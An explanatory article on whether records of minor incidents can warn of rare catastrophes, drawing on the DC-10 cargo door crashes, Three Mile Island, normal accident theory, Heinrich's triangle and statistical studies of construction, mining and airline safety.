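# Early warning of rare catastrophic failures from incident data

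## Incidents, near misses and the problem of rare catastrophes

Early warning from incident data is the practice of using records of small failures to judge whether a much larger failure is becoming more likely. Airlines, nuclear regulators, chemical companies and hospitals keep such records, and several groups now keep them for artificial intelligence. Catastrophes are usually so rare that by the time enough have happened to estimate their frequency, the losses are enormous. Small failures are more common and less harmful. Whether they help predict a catastrophe depends on how the two are connected, and the history of one aircraft door shows a very close connection.

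### The DC-10 cargo door

On June 12, 1972, an American Airlines DC-10, McDonnell Douglas's new three-engined wide-body jet, took off from Detroit with 67 people aboard. Near Windsor, Ontario, at about 11,750 feet, the rear cargo door blew out. Air rushed out of the hold while the cabin above stayed at full pressure, and the pressure difference broke the cabin floor. The cables to the tail surfaces and the rear engine ran through the floor beams, so the crew lost the rudder and much of their pitch control. They still managed to land back at Detroit. Eleven people had minor injuries.

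The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Report, American Airlines, Inc., McDonnell Douglas DC-10-10, N103AA* (1973) describes how the cargo door was closed. An electric motor was supposed to drive four latches fully closed. A worker then pulled down a handle, which slid a lockpin behind each latch, shut a small vent door and switched off a warning light in the cockpit. The handle was not supposed to move unless the latches were fully closed. At Detroit it would not move under normal force, so the ramp agent pushed it with his knee. Later tests showed that about 120 pounds of force could stow the handle with the lockpins out of place, and that as it bent, the mechanism could also switch off the warning light. A single linkage worked the handle, the vent door and the light, so one hard push could defeat all three.

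The NTSB asked for a lock that would close only if the pins were in place, and for vents between the cabin and hold to reduce the load on the floor if a door was lost. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) replied that airlines were already checking the doors and would soon modify them, and that complete venting might not be feasible. According to the FAA's later account, the agency had drafted an airworthiness directive, which is a legally binding order, but did not release it. Instead, it accepted the manufacturer's offer to send out service bulletins, which airlines did not have to follow.

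On March 3, 1974, a Turkish Airlines DC-10 left Paris for London. The same door blew out at about 11,000 feet, the floor gave way, and 77 seconds later the aircraft hit a forest, killing all 346 people aboard. One of the bulletins had called for a support plate to stop anyone forcing the handle. Investigators found no plate on the recovered door, although McDonnell Douglas had recorded fitting one.

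The load on the floor accounted for much of the difference between the two outcomes. The section above the door was a lounge with no seats and, at the time, no passengers on the American aircraft, while on the Turkish aircraft it held rows of occupied seats. The Turkish aircraft's floor collapse cut all the cables to the elevators, the surfaces that control pitch. The French accident investigation bureau, BEA, also contrasts the lightly loaded floor in 1972 with the heavily loaded one in 1974. The American captain's preparation helped too. He had spent hours in a simulator practising flying the DC-10 on its engines alone, according to Smithsonian magazine's *A Tale of Two DC-10s*.

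Windsor is close to the ideal case of a small event that warns of a large one. It exposed nearly the whole path to the later disaster, and the rest depended on seating and skill. Nobody needed statistics to see the danger. McDonnell Douglas nevertheless described Windsor as an isolated incident, which is a claim about frequency. That claim was already doubtful, because Time's *Debacle of the DC-10* reports that a cargo hatch had blown off during certification tests in 1970. Most small failures reveal far less of the path to disaster than Windsor did, and for those, claims about frequency matter a good deal.

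### Incidents, near misses, precursors and hazard

An incident is an unwanted event in which a system causes harm or departs from its intended safe operation. Incidents can be trivial. Three months before the Windsor accident, for example, the aircraft's cargo door would not close electrically and someone had to latch it by hand.

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, because of luck or a remaining safeguard. In *Defining and Analyzing Precursors*, the nuclear safety consultant William Corcoran (2004) gives the example of a steam pipe that broke at the Millstone nuclear plant in the mid-1990s while the workers happened to be at lunch.

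A precursor is an event or condition that completes part of a known path to a catastrophe. A relief valve that sticks open in a nuclear reactor is a precursor to a meltdown, because coolant can escape through it. The definition covers only known paths, so it can miss events on paths that nobody has identified yet. Such valves had stuck before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, but Corcoran points out that few if any reactor engineers then believed that operators would fail to recognise the symptoms. As a rough sum, Corcoran describes a catastrophe as a precursor, plus whatever makes matters worse, minus whatever was holding the damage back. In the Windsor incident, a loaded floor would have made matters worse, and the captain's rehearsal helped hold the damage back.

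These definitions overlap, and Windsor fits all three. Usage also varies between industries. The National Academy of Engineering's *The Accident Precursors Project* (2004) defines a precursor as any condition, event or sequence that leads up to an accident, while the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses the word only for events above a set level of severity. Precursor counts from two organisations may therefore measure quite different things.

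The hazard is the chance of a catastrophe per unit of exposure, for example the chance that a given DC-10 flight would end in a crash because of its cargo door. Nobody can observe it directly. Exposure is the amount of activity in which an incident could occur, such as miles driven or years of reactor operation. The best unit depends on the type of failure. For a cargo door, flights are a better unit than flying hours, because someone closes the door before each flight and the pressure builds as the aircraft climbs, however long the journey.

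The incident rate is the number of incidents divided by the exposure. Suppose an airline records 20 door faults in 100,000 flights one year and 40 in 200,000 flights the next. The count has doubled, but the rate is 2 per 10,000 flights in both years, so the doors are no worse than before. The count still matters for some purposes, because with twice as many flights at the same hazard per flight, the airline should expect twice as many disasters. That increase in total danger requires a different remedy from a failing latch.

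### How much counts vary by chance

Even a complete and honest count moves up and down by luck. The standard description of this is the Poisson model, which applies to events that occur independently of one another at a constant average rate. Multiply the rate by the exposure to get the expected number of incidents, written λ (lambda). The probability of seeing exactly *k* incidents is then

P(k) = λ^k × e^(−λ) / k!

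where e is about 2.718 and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k (with 0! equal to 1). If an airline expects 4 incidents a year, for instance, the chance of a year with none is e^(−4), or about 1.8%. The typical scatter around the expected number, its standard deviation, is the square root of λ. Scatter therefore grows more slowly than the count, and large counts are steadier in proportion than small ones.

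| Expected incidents per year | Typical scatter | Range that covers at least 95% of years | Chance of none | Chance of at least double the expected number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (100%) | 0 to 3 | 37% | 26% |
| 4 | 2 (50%) | 1 to 8 | 1.8% | 5% |
| 25 | 5 (20%) | 16 to 35 | practically nil | less than 0.001% |

A safety manager who expects one incident in a year and sees two has learned almost nothing, because two or more will occur in about one year in four even if the system hasn't changed. Seeing 8 when 4 were expected is suggestive, but a manager with twenty such records should expect roughly one of them to do this by chance every year. Seeing 50 when 25 were expected is hardly ever due to chance.

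Catastrophes belong above the top row of the table because their expected number is well under 1. If a fleet makes 250,000 flights a year at a hazard of one crash per million flights, the expected number of crashes is 0.25 a year, and 78% of years pass without one. If the hazard doubles, 61% do. The chance of five years in a row without a crash is 29% at the old hazard and 8% at the new one, so a long clean record is weak evidence that the hazard hasn't changed. Counting small events helps in practice because it can raise the expected number enough to move a record from the top of the table to the bottom.

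The model's two assumptions often fail in real fleets. The FAA notes that badly adjusted warning switches on DC-10 cargo doors were common at the time of the Paris crash. When aircraft share a fault like this, failures may cluster, and every repair or design change alters the rate. Real counts then vary more than the table suggests, and a manager who relies on the table will see trends that are not there.

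### From hazard to action

Incident data gives a useful warning only if five steps all succeed, in order. The hazard must produce small events. People or instruments must notice and record them. The records must yield a rate and a trend. Someone must relate the trend to the chance of a catastrophe, and someone must then act.

Some hazards may produce no small events before a catastrophe. The National Academy of Engineering observes that one hidden flaw can mean a technology is much less safe than people believed. If the flaw has no effect until it destroys the system, there are no earlier events to count.

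Even when small events occur, they may leave no trace. The man who closed the door in Paris said he noticed nothing abnormal. The window for checking the lockpins was too narrow to use easily, and nobody looked through it. Corcoran raises the same doubt about the supersonic airliner Concorde, which crashed in 2000 after striking an object on the runway. The files held about half a dozen earlier events with runway debris or burst tyres, but nobody knows how many times a Concorde had rolled past debris unharmed.

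Incident records can also mislead. Reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a voluntary scheme that NASA runs for American aviation, rose tenfold between 1983 and 1991, while accident rates stayed roughly level. *Flirting with Disaster* (Phimister, Bier and Kunreuther, 2005) suggests that this rise may reflect greater willingness to report, and contrasts it with railways, where equipment automatically logs every train that passes a red signal. A rise in that count is much harder to attribute to willingness to report.

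Before the DC-10 cargo door blowout over Windsor, three airlines had told McDonnell Douglas that the electric latches on their cargo doors were not working properly. On May 30, 1972, thirteen days before the blowout, the company issued a service bulletin recommending thicker wiring, which was the right repair for weak latch motors. However, the bulletin described the consequence of the fault as flight delays and did not mention that a partly closed latch could lead to the collapse of the cabin floor.

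After Windsor that connection was plain, and the failure was in acting on it. In *DC-10 Case*, John Fielder describes a "gentleman's agreement" between the head of the FAA and McDonnell Douglas, which spared the company bad publicity while it competed with Lockheed for the same market. Two weeks after the accident, Dan Applegate, an engineer at Convair, the subcontractor for the doors, wrote a strong memo warning his managers that the proposed repairs were weak. They did not pass it on, because under their contract Convair might have had to pay for the changes. Four days after the Paris crash, the FAA made the bulletins compulsory. An earlier order might not have saved the Turkish aircraft, as the FAA points out, because the paperwork already showed the work as complete.

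### Two starting points

People who study such failures start from opposed views. Some think disasters give warning. Corcoran writes that severe events "from out of the blue" are rare, and that those that seem to fit the description had precursors nobody recognised. Others think disasters in complex systems come from combinations of failures that nobody had seen before, a view the sociologist Charles Perrow developed into normal accident theory.

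The DC-10 case supports Corcoran, but his general claim is hard to test because almost anything can be called a precursor after the fact. For Davis-Besse, an Ohio nuclear plant where workers found severe damage to the lid of the reactor vessel in 2002, he lists eighteen precursors, including the alloy in the reactor's fittings, "time, temperature, and stress", and small cracks that he marks as not directly knowable. Other plants had the same alloy. The National Academy of Engineering warns here of hindsight bias, the tendency to believe after an accident that anyone watching should have seen it coming. A fair test would ask someone who did not know which plant had the damaged lid to identify it from the records of many plants.

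## How small failures combine into a catastrophe

Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984) argues that some systems will eventually have a major accident however well people design and run them, because small failures will combine in a way that nobody foresaw. Perrow began studying accidents when he wrote a paper for the presidential commission on Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania nuclear plant where a reactor partly melted in March 1979. He then looked for the same pattern in chemical plants, ships, aircraft and dams. If he is right, a long list of small failures may give little idea of which combination will cause a major accident.

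### Complexity and coupling

Any part of a system can fail, including its design, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies and surroundings, so designers add backups, buffers and alarms. *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow's 2001 encyclopedia entry, explains that two or more failures, perhaps quite small ones, can interact in a way that no designer or trainer anticipated, bypass the safeguards and confuse the operators. Perrow calls a system interactively complex if its parts can affect one another in unplanned and hard-to-see ways. In a linear system, such as an assembly line, parts affect one another in an expected order. Systems differ in their degree of complexity, and even in a very complex plant most interactions are planned and visible.

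One source of complexity is the physical closeness of parts. Perrow's book describes how the tanker Dauntless Colocotronis grazed a sunken wreck in the Mississippi. The crew felt only a slight jar, but the gash happened to lie where an oil tank adjoined the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, thinned in the heat, and leaked through the seal around a shaft into the engine room, where it evaporated and exploded. Someone reading a log of scraped hulls would not have expected an engine-room fire.

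Tight coupling means a design has little slack, so one failure spreads before anyone can step in. The process cannot wait, its steps must come in a fixed order, and any substitute or backup has to be there from the start. Perrow's *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981) gives the example of the plant's steam generators, which carried heat away from the reactor and could boil dry in two or three minutes, compared with 15 or 30 minutes in some other designs.

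Perrow placed systems on a chart with these two properties as its axes. A few of his examples give the idea:

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft |
| **Loose coupling** | Most manufacturing, post offices | Universities, research firms |

A dam can fail disastrously, but engineers understand how one failure leads to the next and can prepare for it. A university is full of unexpected interactions, but it can find another teacher or reverse a bad decision. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, so its operators face failures they do not understand and have no time to work them out. In Perrow's view, better management doesn't fully solve this, because tight coupling requires quick, central decisions, while complexity requires people close to the equipment to use their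 own judgement.

Perrow calls the resulting accident a normal accident, or system accident. He uses "normal" to mean unavoidable, though such accidents may be very rare.

### Three Mile Island, failure by failure

At Three Mile Island, water in a closed, pressurised loop carried heat from the reactor core to a second loop, where it produced steam to drive the turbine. At 36 seconds past 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, with the plant at 97% power, the pumps that fed the second loop stopped. The likely cause, according to Ohio University's *Book Review* of Perrow's work, was about a cup of water that had leaked from a seal in the second loop's purification equipment and set off a false signal.

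Two emergency pumps started at once, but both were pushing against valves that workers had closed for maintenance two days earlier and had not reopened. Two lights on the control panel might have revealed this, but a repair tag hanging from a switch covered one of them, and eight minutes passed before anyone noticed the closed valves.

Heat could no longer escape from the reactor. The reactor shut itself down, but a core gives off heat for days after shutdown, and the pressure rose. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure, as designed. It should have closed 13 seconds into the accident, but it stuck open for 2 hours and 22 minutes while the water that cooled the core drained away, according to the commission's account of the first day in TMIA's *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*.

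The fourth failure was an indicator light. The owners had installed a cheap version after an earlier failure of the same valve. It showed only that the control system had sent the valve a signal to close, not whether the valve had closed. The operators saw the light and believed the valve was shut.

A high-pressure injection system then came on automatically and poured cold water into the core, enough to make up for the leak. The operators cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100 because the water level was rising in the pressurizer, a tank that normally holds a cushion of steam to absorb shocks in the pipes. They had been trained never to let it fill. Steam forming in the core was pushing the level up, but no instrument measured the water in the core directly. More than 100 alarms went off, and the printer that logged them fell more than an hour and a half behind. The President's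 Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) concluded that if the operators had left the injection alone, the core would have escaped damage even with the valve stuck open.

Over half the reactor core melted at Three Mile Island. About two hours into the accident, a colleague of the operators arrived and had the insight that, according to Perrow, saved the rest of the core. The accident released only small amounts of radiation, and the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* reports no detectable health effects.

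### What a list of component failures leaves out

Three of the four failures had happened before, and the fourth involved the new light. Perrow believes the operators would easily have handled any one of them alone. The relief valve had failed at least 11 times at other plants and once at this one. The purifying equipment had shut the plant down twice. Operators testified that with one or two thousand valves in the plant, they expected to find one or two in the wrong position from time to time.

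Data on individual components was plentiful, but data on combined failures is scarce because there are so many possible combinations. A thousand valves form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. Even decades of perfect records on every valve could show almost none of these groups failing together. Nearly all of these combinations would be harmless, which makes the few dangerous ones harder to find.

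Suppose a plant's first barrier fails ten times a year, and each of the two barriers behind it fails on 1 demand in 100. If those two fail independently, both fail on 1 occasion in 10,000 (1/100 × 1/100), so a catastrophe happens once in 1,000 years on average. Now suppose a shared cause, such as a single careless maintenance job, disables both of them on one occasion in ten. A catastrophe then happens about once a year. The first barrier still fails ten times a year, so a manager who counts only those failures cannot tell the two situations apart.

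A shared cause that strikes in one case in ten would soon make itself known. One that strikes in one case in 1,000 is more insidious:

| How often a shared cause disables both later barriers | First-barrier failures per year | Expected second-barrier failures in 20 years | Time between catastrophes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 10 | 2.0 | 1,000 years |
| 1 case in 1,000 | 10 | 2.2 | About 90 years |
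| 1 case in 10 | 10 | 22 | About 1 year |

In the middle row, the hazard is eleven times higher than with no shared cause, but a careful 20-year record of the second barrier would barely differ. The closed valves at Three Mile Island were this type of shared cause. The plant had two emergency pumps in case one failed, but a single maintenance job made both useless.

Adding a fourth barrier can introduce new causes of failure that the barriers share. Perrow's book cites E. W. Hagen, an editor of the journal *Nuclear Safety*, who traced such common failures to "adding complexity to system designs", often by engineers who were trying to prevent them. Incident records would be more useful if they included the state of every other barrier each time one failed. Nuclear regulators use roughly this information to score precursors.

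The size of connected failures might also give a warning that a count of failures would miss. Robert Frosch of Harvard sketches a model of this in *Notes toward a Theory of Accident Precursors and Catastrophic System Failure*. He treats a machine as a branching network in which each link between two parts fails with probability *p*. A string of connected failed links is an accident, and a string that reaches the centre is a catastrophe. If each part has *z* links and the network is endless, catastrophes become possible once *p* passes 1/(*z* − 1). When *z* is 3, this threshold is one half, and below it the average number of parts in the cluster around any given part is (1 + *p*)/(1 − 2*p*). As *p* rises from 0.40 to 0.49, an increase of less than a quarter, that average grows more than tenfold, from 7 to about 75.

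Frosch calls this a toy model and says it needs testing against real data. It assumes that links fail independently, and no working plant has close to half its links broken. Still, it suggests that investigators should record how far each failure spread, not just that it happened.

### Disasters that incubate

In *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), the British sociologist Barry Turner studied the years before disasters and found what he called an incubation period, during which warnings pile up and people miss or ignore them. He described disasters as failures of foresight. People could in principle prevent a disaster that has warnings, although Turner accepted that luck would always play a part. The article *Barry Turner* quotes him on the limits "upon our ability to prevent disaster".

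Cooke's *Learning from Incidents* (2003) describes an example of Turner's pattern, a 1997 explosion at a Shell chemical plant in Deer Park, Texas. The drive shaft had blown out of a valve and released a cloud of flammable gas. The same type of valve had failed in a similar way several times before, at this plant and at other Shell sites, but the company had not adequately shared the lessons. In this case, past valve failures were a good guide to the risk because the accident resulted from one recurring fault.

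High reliability theory was more hopeful. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Karl Weick and others studied organisations that rarely fail in demanding conditions, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe found that people in such organisations are preoccupied with failure, reluctant to simplify, and willing to defer to whoever knows most about the problem. On a carrier's flight deck, a strict naval hierarchy becomes a flat group in which anyone can warn of danger. This seems to resolve Perrow's dilemma, because the same organisation can be centralised and decentralised at different times. Small failures are also valuable to these organisations because they show where the defences are weak.

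It is doubtful whether these habits would work elsewhere. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) argues that the findings have limited use for complex, high-risk systems. Selection is also a problem, because organisations that seem reliable may have been lucky. When disasters are rare, a record without one is weak evidence either way.

### Davis-Besse and the dispute over Three Mile Island

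In *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?* (2001), the sociologist Andrew Hopkins disputes Perrow's account of the accident central to his theory. Hopkins argues that Three Mile Island was not a normal accident, and that management failures, particularly in passing on information, readily explain it. The best evidence for this comes from Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant where severe damage to the reactor lid was later found, in 2002.

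On September 24, 1977, an event at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant began almost exactly as Three Mile Island's would, according to Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor on duty, in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*. Babcock & Wilcox made both reactors. The steam generator lost its water supply and the relief valve stuck open. The pressurizer level rose while the pressure fell, and the operators cut back the injection of cooling water. They were luckier than the operators at Three Mile Island because the plant was running at only 9% power and, after about 20 minutes, they closed a second valve that blocked the leak.

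At least three people saw what this meant. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox wrote that at full power the same event would quite possibly, perhaps probably, have exposed the core and damaged fuel. In January 1978, an official at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission pointed out that operators were likely to make this mistake. Carlyle Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, had separately worked out how a rising pressurizer level could mislead them. None of these warnings reached the operators at Three Mile Island. According to Perrow, the Babcock & Wilcox memo went from the engineers to the customer service division, where it stalled for months. When an engineer asked the manager about it at the water cooler, the manager said something like "it's okay, no problem," and the engineer could not tell which problem he meant.

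*On the Edge* (Marcus and Nichols, 1999) lists Three Mile Island as an exact replica of events in Ohio and Switzerland. NEI Magazine calls the response to the Ohio event, at Davis-Besse, the most notorious of the industry's blind spots. The industry's own calculations also contained a warning. The President's Commission noted that, based on a 1974 study of reactor risks, people should have expected an accident like Three Mile Island within the 400 reactor-years that American plants had accumulated by the time it happened.

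Perrow had already answered much of this in his 1981 article. American utilities sent the regulator about 2,000 event reports a year, and it had no reasonable system for analysing them. At that rate, about 3,000 reports arrived between Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island, and it became obvious which one mattered only after the accident. Perrow also defends the manager who let the memo wait, since the manager had other safety work that seemed more urgent at the time. The right advice was unclear too. Some experts at Babcock & Wilcox, the manufacturer, feared that leaving the injection on would fill the pressurizer and damage the plant. The company changed its instructions after the accident, but the new ones proved dangerous at another plant a few months later, and it moved back towards the old ones.

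John Downer, a sociologist of technology, defends normal accident theory differently in *Anatomy of a Disaster* (2010). Hopkins had complained in *The limits of normal accident theory* (1999) that the theory covers very few accidents, and Downer replies that it was only meant to cover a few. He adds that a normal accident happens when trivial faults coincide by chance, so the one at Three Mile Island might not recur even if the plant ran unaltered for ten thousand years.

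Downer is probably right about the exact sequence, including the leaking seal and the repair tag. But a stuck valve followed by a cut in the injection destroyed the core, and that combination had occurred eighteen months earlier. Hopkins has the better case on Three Mile Island itself. Several engineers had picked out the important report, and one had described the consequences correctly, which weakens Perrow's point about the 3,000 reports. Perrow's reply holds only for the trouble over the instructions, because even someone who has identified a precursor may not know what to do about it.

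### Near misses with nuclear weapons

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan examined accidents and near misses in the American nuclear weapons system to see whether normal accident theory or high reliability theory explained them better. Perrow reports in *Accidents, Normal* that Sagan found high reliability theory inadequate.

Sagan's reasons, as Cooke summarises them, apply directly to incident records: the causes of an incident are often ambiguous, investigations are political, people cover up mistakes, and rival organisations keep secrets from one another. An organisation may therefore have many near misses and learn very little from them. Sagan also argued that backups and safety devices can do more harm than good. Hopkins objects that adding interest groups and power to normal accident theory replaces it with a different theory. The objection has some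 force, because an organisation can only hide warnings that it had.

### Accidents from gaps in knowledge

Downer thinks nobody can foresee another group of accidents, which he calls epistemic accidents. They happen because an engineering belief turns out to be false, although people had good reasons to hold it. His example is Aloha Airlines Flight 243, a Boeing 737 that lost an 18-foot strip of its fuselage at 24,000 feet over Hawaii on April 28, 1988. One flight attendant died, and the pilots landed the aircraft.

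Boeing had designed the fuselage to give a warning. Straps divided the metal skin into 10-inch panels, so that a crack would make one panel flap open and release the air safely. Engineers also believed that cracks grew slowly enough for inspectors to find them first. They had pressurised a test section 150,000 times, twice its planned life, without a major crack. But that section was new, well bonded and dry, while the Aloha aircraft was 19 years old, poorly bonded and exposed to salt air. Tiny cracks along a row of its rivets suddenly joined into one long crack, which the straps did not contain, so no panel flapped open first to release the air safely.

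Downer grants that inspectors might have spotted the cracks had they known what to look for, and the NTSB criticised the airline's maintenance. Some signs were therefore present, but engineers had no reason to see a row of tiny cracks as dangerous.

Epistemic accidents are likely to recur because every machine of the same design is built on the same false belief, so the first accident is a strong warning of the next. For example, two de Havilland Comet airliners broke up within four months in 1954 before investigators traced the fault to stress around their square windows. Downer expects such accidents most often in new kinds of technology, where engineers have the least experience.

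### Which accidents give usable signals

The theories disagree less about whether small failures occur than about whether anyone could use them in time:

| View | Accidents with usable signals beforehand | Accidents without them |
|---|---|---|
| Turner | Most disasters, during incubation | Those that turn on chance |
| High reliability theory | Most serious accidents, if staff look for small failures | Those in organisations that do not look |
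| Hopkins | Most major accidents, including Three Mile Island | Few, if any |
| Perrow | Component failure accidents | System accidents, whose combination is new |
| Sagan | Many, though organisations often waste the signals | System accidents |
| Downer | Component failures and repeat epistemic accidents | System accidents and the first epistemic accident of its kind |

Perrow holds that component failure accidents are far more common than system accidents, and he considers Bhopal, Chernobyl, the Exxon Valdez oil spill and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger avoidable. The boundary between the two types is not always clear. Perrow's book treats the DC-10 cargo door crashes as system accidents, while Downer argues that they were component failures because they can be traced to a single faulty latch.

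The design of a system may be a better guide to true system accidents than its incidents are. Cooke describes a study in which Frederick Wolf measured the complexity of 36 oil refineries from their processes, connections and possible states. The more complex refineries tended to spill hazardous materials more often, as Perrow's theory would predict, but complexity had no significant correlation with the overall rate of injuries and illnesses. Some of the simpler refineries also reported no spills and supplied no injury data, so part of the difference in spills may reflect what refineries chose to report.

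## Does the number of minor incidents track the number of disasters?

Most companies judge their safety by how many workers get hurt. Among the refineries Wolf studied, the more complex ones tended to spill more without injuring more people, which is a reason to doubt this practice. Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company and published *Industrial Accident Prevention* in 1931, did much to establish it.

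### Heinrich's triangle

After studying about 50,000 incidents, Heinrich estimated that for every accident with a major injury there were 29 with minor injuries and 300 with none. People usually draw this as a triangle with the major injury at the top. In 1969 Frank Bird produced a version from about 1.75 million accident reports, with 10 minor injuries, 30 cases of property damage and 600 near misses for each serious injury. The near misses, which form the bottom layer of Bird's triangle, came from interviews with workers, while the other figures came from the reports.

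Neither man counted disasters. Heinrich's major injuries were those reported to an insurer or a state compensation board, which could include a broken wrist. His ratio also applied only to groups of 330 similar accidents, such as slips on the same wet floor. Safety managers later dropped both limits and used the ratio to relate deaths or explosions to mishaps of every kind.

The triangle was appealing because of the common cause hypothesis, the claim that minor and major accidents have the same causes, so minor ones can serve as a proxy for major ones. But the ratio of minor to major accidents in the past does not show that a company which halves its minor accidents will also halve its major ones. For example, a town might have 300 colds for every heart attack, year after year, yet curing the colds would not prevent the heart attacks.

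Heinrich's triangle is unreliable even as a description of incident counts. *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018) gives totals for American mines from 2000 to 2012. For every year in which a mine had a death, the mines as a group had about 2 permanently disabling injuries, 149 injuries that cost working days, 71 lesser injuries and 33 events that hurt nobody. The middle category is the largest because mines had to report only certain injury-free events, such as roof falls and fires that burned for more than 30 minutes. Different reporting rules would give a different ratio. Nobody can check Heinrich's own figures, because his original data are not available.

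Researchers disagree about whether minor and severe events have the same causes. A study of British railways found similar causes for both, while other researchers found distinct ones.

### Recordable injuries and deaths in construction

For early warning, the prediction that serious incidents will fall when minor ones do matters more than the ratio between them, and it seems to have failed in construction. Minor injuries fell over about a decade while the rate of serious injuries and deaths stayed flat, according to CU Boulder's *A life-saving mission*, which describes the work of the university's Construction Safety Research Alliance.

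Researchers from the alliance tested the link more directly in *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues, 2020), using monthly counts of injuries, deaths and hours worked from ten construction companies over 17 years. TRIR, the total recordable incident rate, is the number of work injuries and illnesses that need more than first aid for every 200,000 hours worked, which is about what 100 full-time employees work in a year. It gives a cut that needs four stitches the same weight as a death and excludes near misses, even those that could have killed someone.

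The first finding was that chance can greatly affect a company's reported injury rate. A company with one injury in 200,000 hours of work reports a rate of 1.0, but under the Poisson model the 95% interval for its true rate runs from 0.18 to 5.66. A company would need about 300 million hours of work, or 150,000 people working full-time for a year, to state a rate of 1.0 to within 0.05.

The researchers then fitted models to each company's history and checked how well they predicted later injury rates. The best model succeeded in only 2% to 4% of trials, and useful predictions needed at least 100 months of data. Changes in the injury rate had no discernible association with deaths. In the 2021 journal version, Hallowell and colleagues conclude that injuries and deaths occur for different reasons.

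Deaths are so rare that the study might have found no link even if one existed. How likely that is depends on the number of deaths, which the journal article does not give, and its total for hours worked cannot be right. It reports 3.26 trillion hours over 15 years, or about 217 billion a year. That is about four fifths of the roughly 275 billion hours all American workers put in during 2007, far too many for ten construction companies. If the true total was 3.26 billion, each company had about 11,000 full-time workers on average, which is realistic.

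On that assumption, the companies' records cover 1.63 million years of full-time work. American construction as a whole had 9.2 deaths per 100,000 full-time workers in 2024, according to Construction Dive. At that rate, the ten companies would have had about 150 deaths in 15 years. Large firms tend to have lower death rates. The Construction Industry Institute's *2025 Safety Summary Report* (2026), which covers 61 organisations, gives an average of 1.64 per 100,000 for 2022 to 2024. At that rate, the companies would have had about 27 deaths.

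Suppose the researchers split the hours into two equal halves, one from periods with many injuries and one from periods with few. A simple calculation gives the chance that an ordinary test, at the usual 5% level, would detect a higher death rate in the high-injury half:

| Deaths in the data | If the death rate is 50% higher | If the death rate is twice as high |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | 10% | 28% |
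| 150 | 66% | 98% |

With 27 deaths, the study would probably have missed even a doubling. With 150, it would almost certainly have caught a doubling but could still have missed a weaker link. The true chances of detection are lower, because monthly injury rates are so noisy that many months would be placed in the wrong half. The null result is therefore evidence against a strong link only if deaths were fairly numerous, and it is poor evidence that injuries and deaths have different causes. The finding that one company's injury rate is mostly noise is much more secure, because it does not depend on deaths.

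The Construction Industry Institute's figures give the null result some support. Its members' death rate fell from 2.63 per 100,000 in 2023 to 0.69 in 2024, while their injury rate has stayed between 0.22 and 0.28 since 2016. If the hours were similar in both years, deaths fell from about 23 to 6, a larger drop than chance would usually produce. Whatever caused the drop barely affected the injury rate. But a single accident can kill several people, and different members may report each year.

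### Mines, where some minor events do predict deaths

Data from American mines provide better evidence on deaths because they cover so many mines. Yorio and Moore followed 27,446 mines that were active for at least two consecutive years, and found 668 cases in which a mine had at least one death in a year. They asked whether a mine's incidents in one year predicted a death there the next year.

Their results are odds ratios. An odds ratio of 1.10 means that each extra event in one year goes with 10% higher odds of a death in the next, and a ratio of 1 means no link. They first tested each type of event alone, then all four types together with the number of hours worked:

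| Event in the previous year | Alone | Allowing for hours and other events |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Injury that cost or restricted working days | 1.10 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Lesser reportable injury | 1.19 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Reportable event with no injury | 1.08 | 1.02 |

Each type of event predicted deaths when considered alone, in large part because mines with more workers have more injuries of every kind and more deaths. Once the researchers adjusted for hours worked, ordinary injuries barely predicted deaths, but permanently disabling injuries and events with no injury still did.

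Events that hurt nobody were a better guide to deaths than injuries that kept someone off work, probably because about three quarters of the injury-free events were falls of rock from the roof or working face of the mine. A rock fall that misses everyone could easily have killed somebody, which is rarely true of an accident that sprains an ankle. Each extra fall would raise the odds of a death by only about 2%, but ten would raise them by about 22% (1.02¹⁰ ≈ 1.22).

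Injury severity was also associated with later deaths. After adjusting for hours worked, mines that lost more than 100 working days to injury in a year had 2.7 times the odds of a death the next year compared with mines that lost none. Mines that lost 1 to 16 days had no higher odds than those that lost none.

Yorio and Moore expect that a mine which reduces its minor incidents will also reduce its deaths, though by an unknown proportion. The study only partly supports this, because it compared mines with more incidents to mines with fewer and did not test what happened when a mine tried to reduce them. Shoring up a bad roof should prevent both near misses and deaths, but handing out better gloves would lower the injury count without preventing roof falls.

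### Airlines with more incidents

Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang found no link between minor incidents and disasters among airlines. Their study, in Flight Safety Foundation's *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (2000), compared major US jet carriers from January 1990 to March 1996. For each carrier, they used the rate of non-fatal events per 100,000 departures and the chance that a passenger on a randomly chosen flight would be killed. The second measure gives more weight to a crash that kills everyone on board than to one that kills a few.

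Airlines with more non-fatal events had, if anything, slightly safer passengers. The correlation with passenger risk was −0.10 for minor incidents and −0.34 for serious but non-fatal accidents, on a scale where 0 means no relation and +1 means the two rise together perfectly. Barnett and Wang conclude that non-fatal events do not help measure an airline's current safety, although safety staff should still study each one.

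That conclusion is too strong for a sample of ten airlines. With so few, chance alone would produce a correlation at least as far from zero as −0.34 about one time in three.

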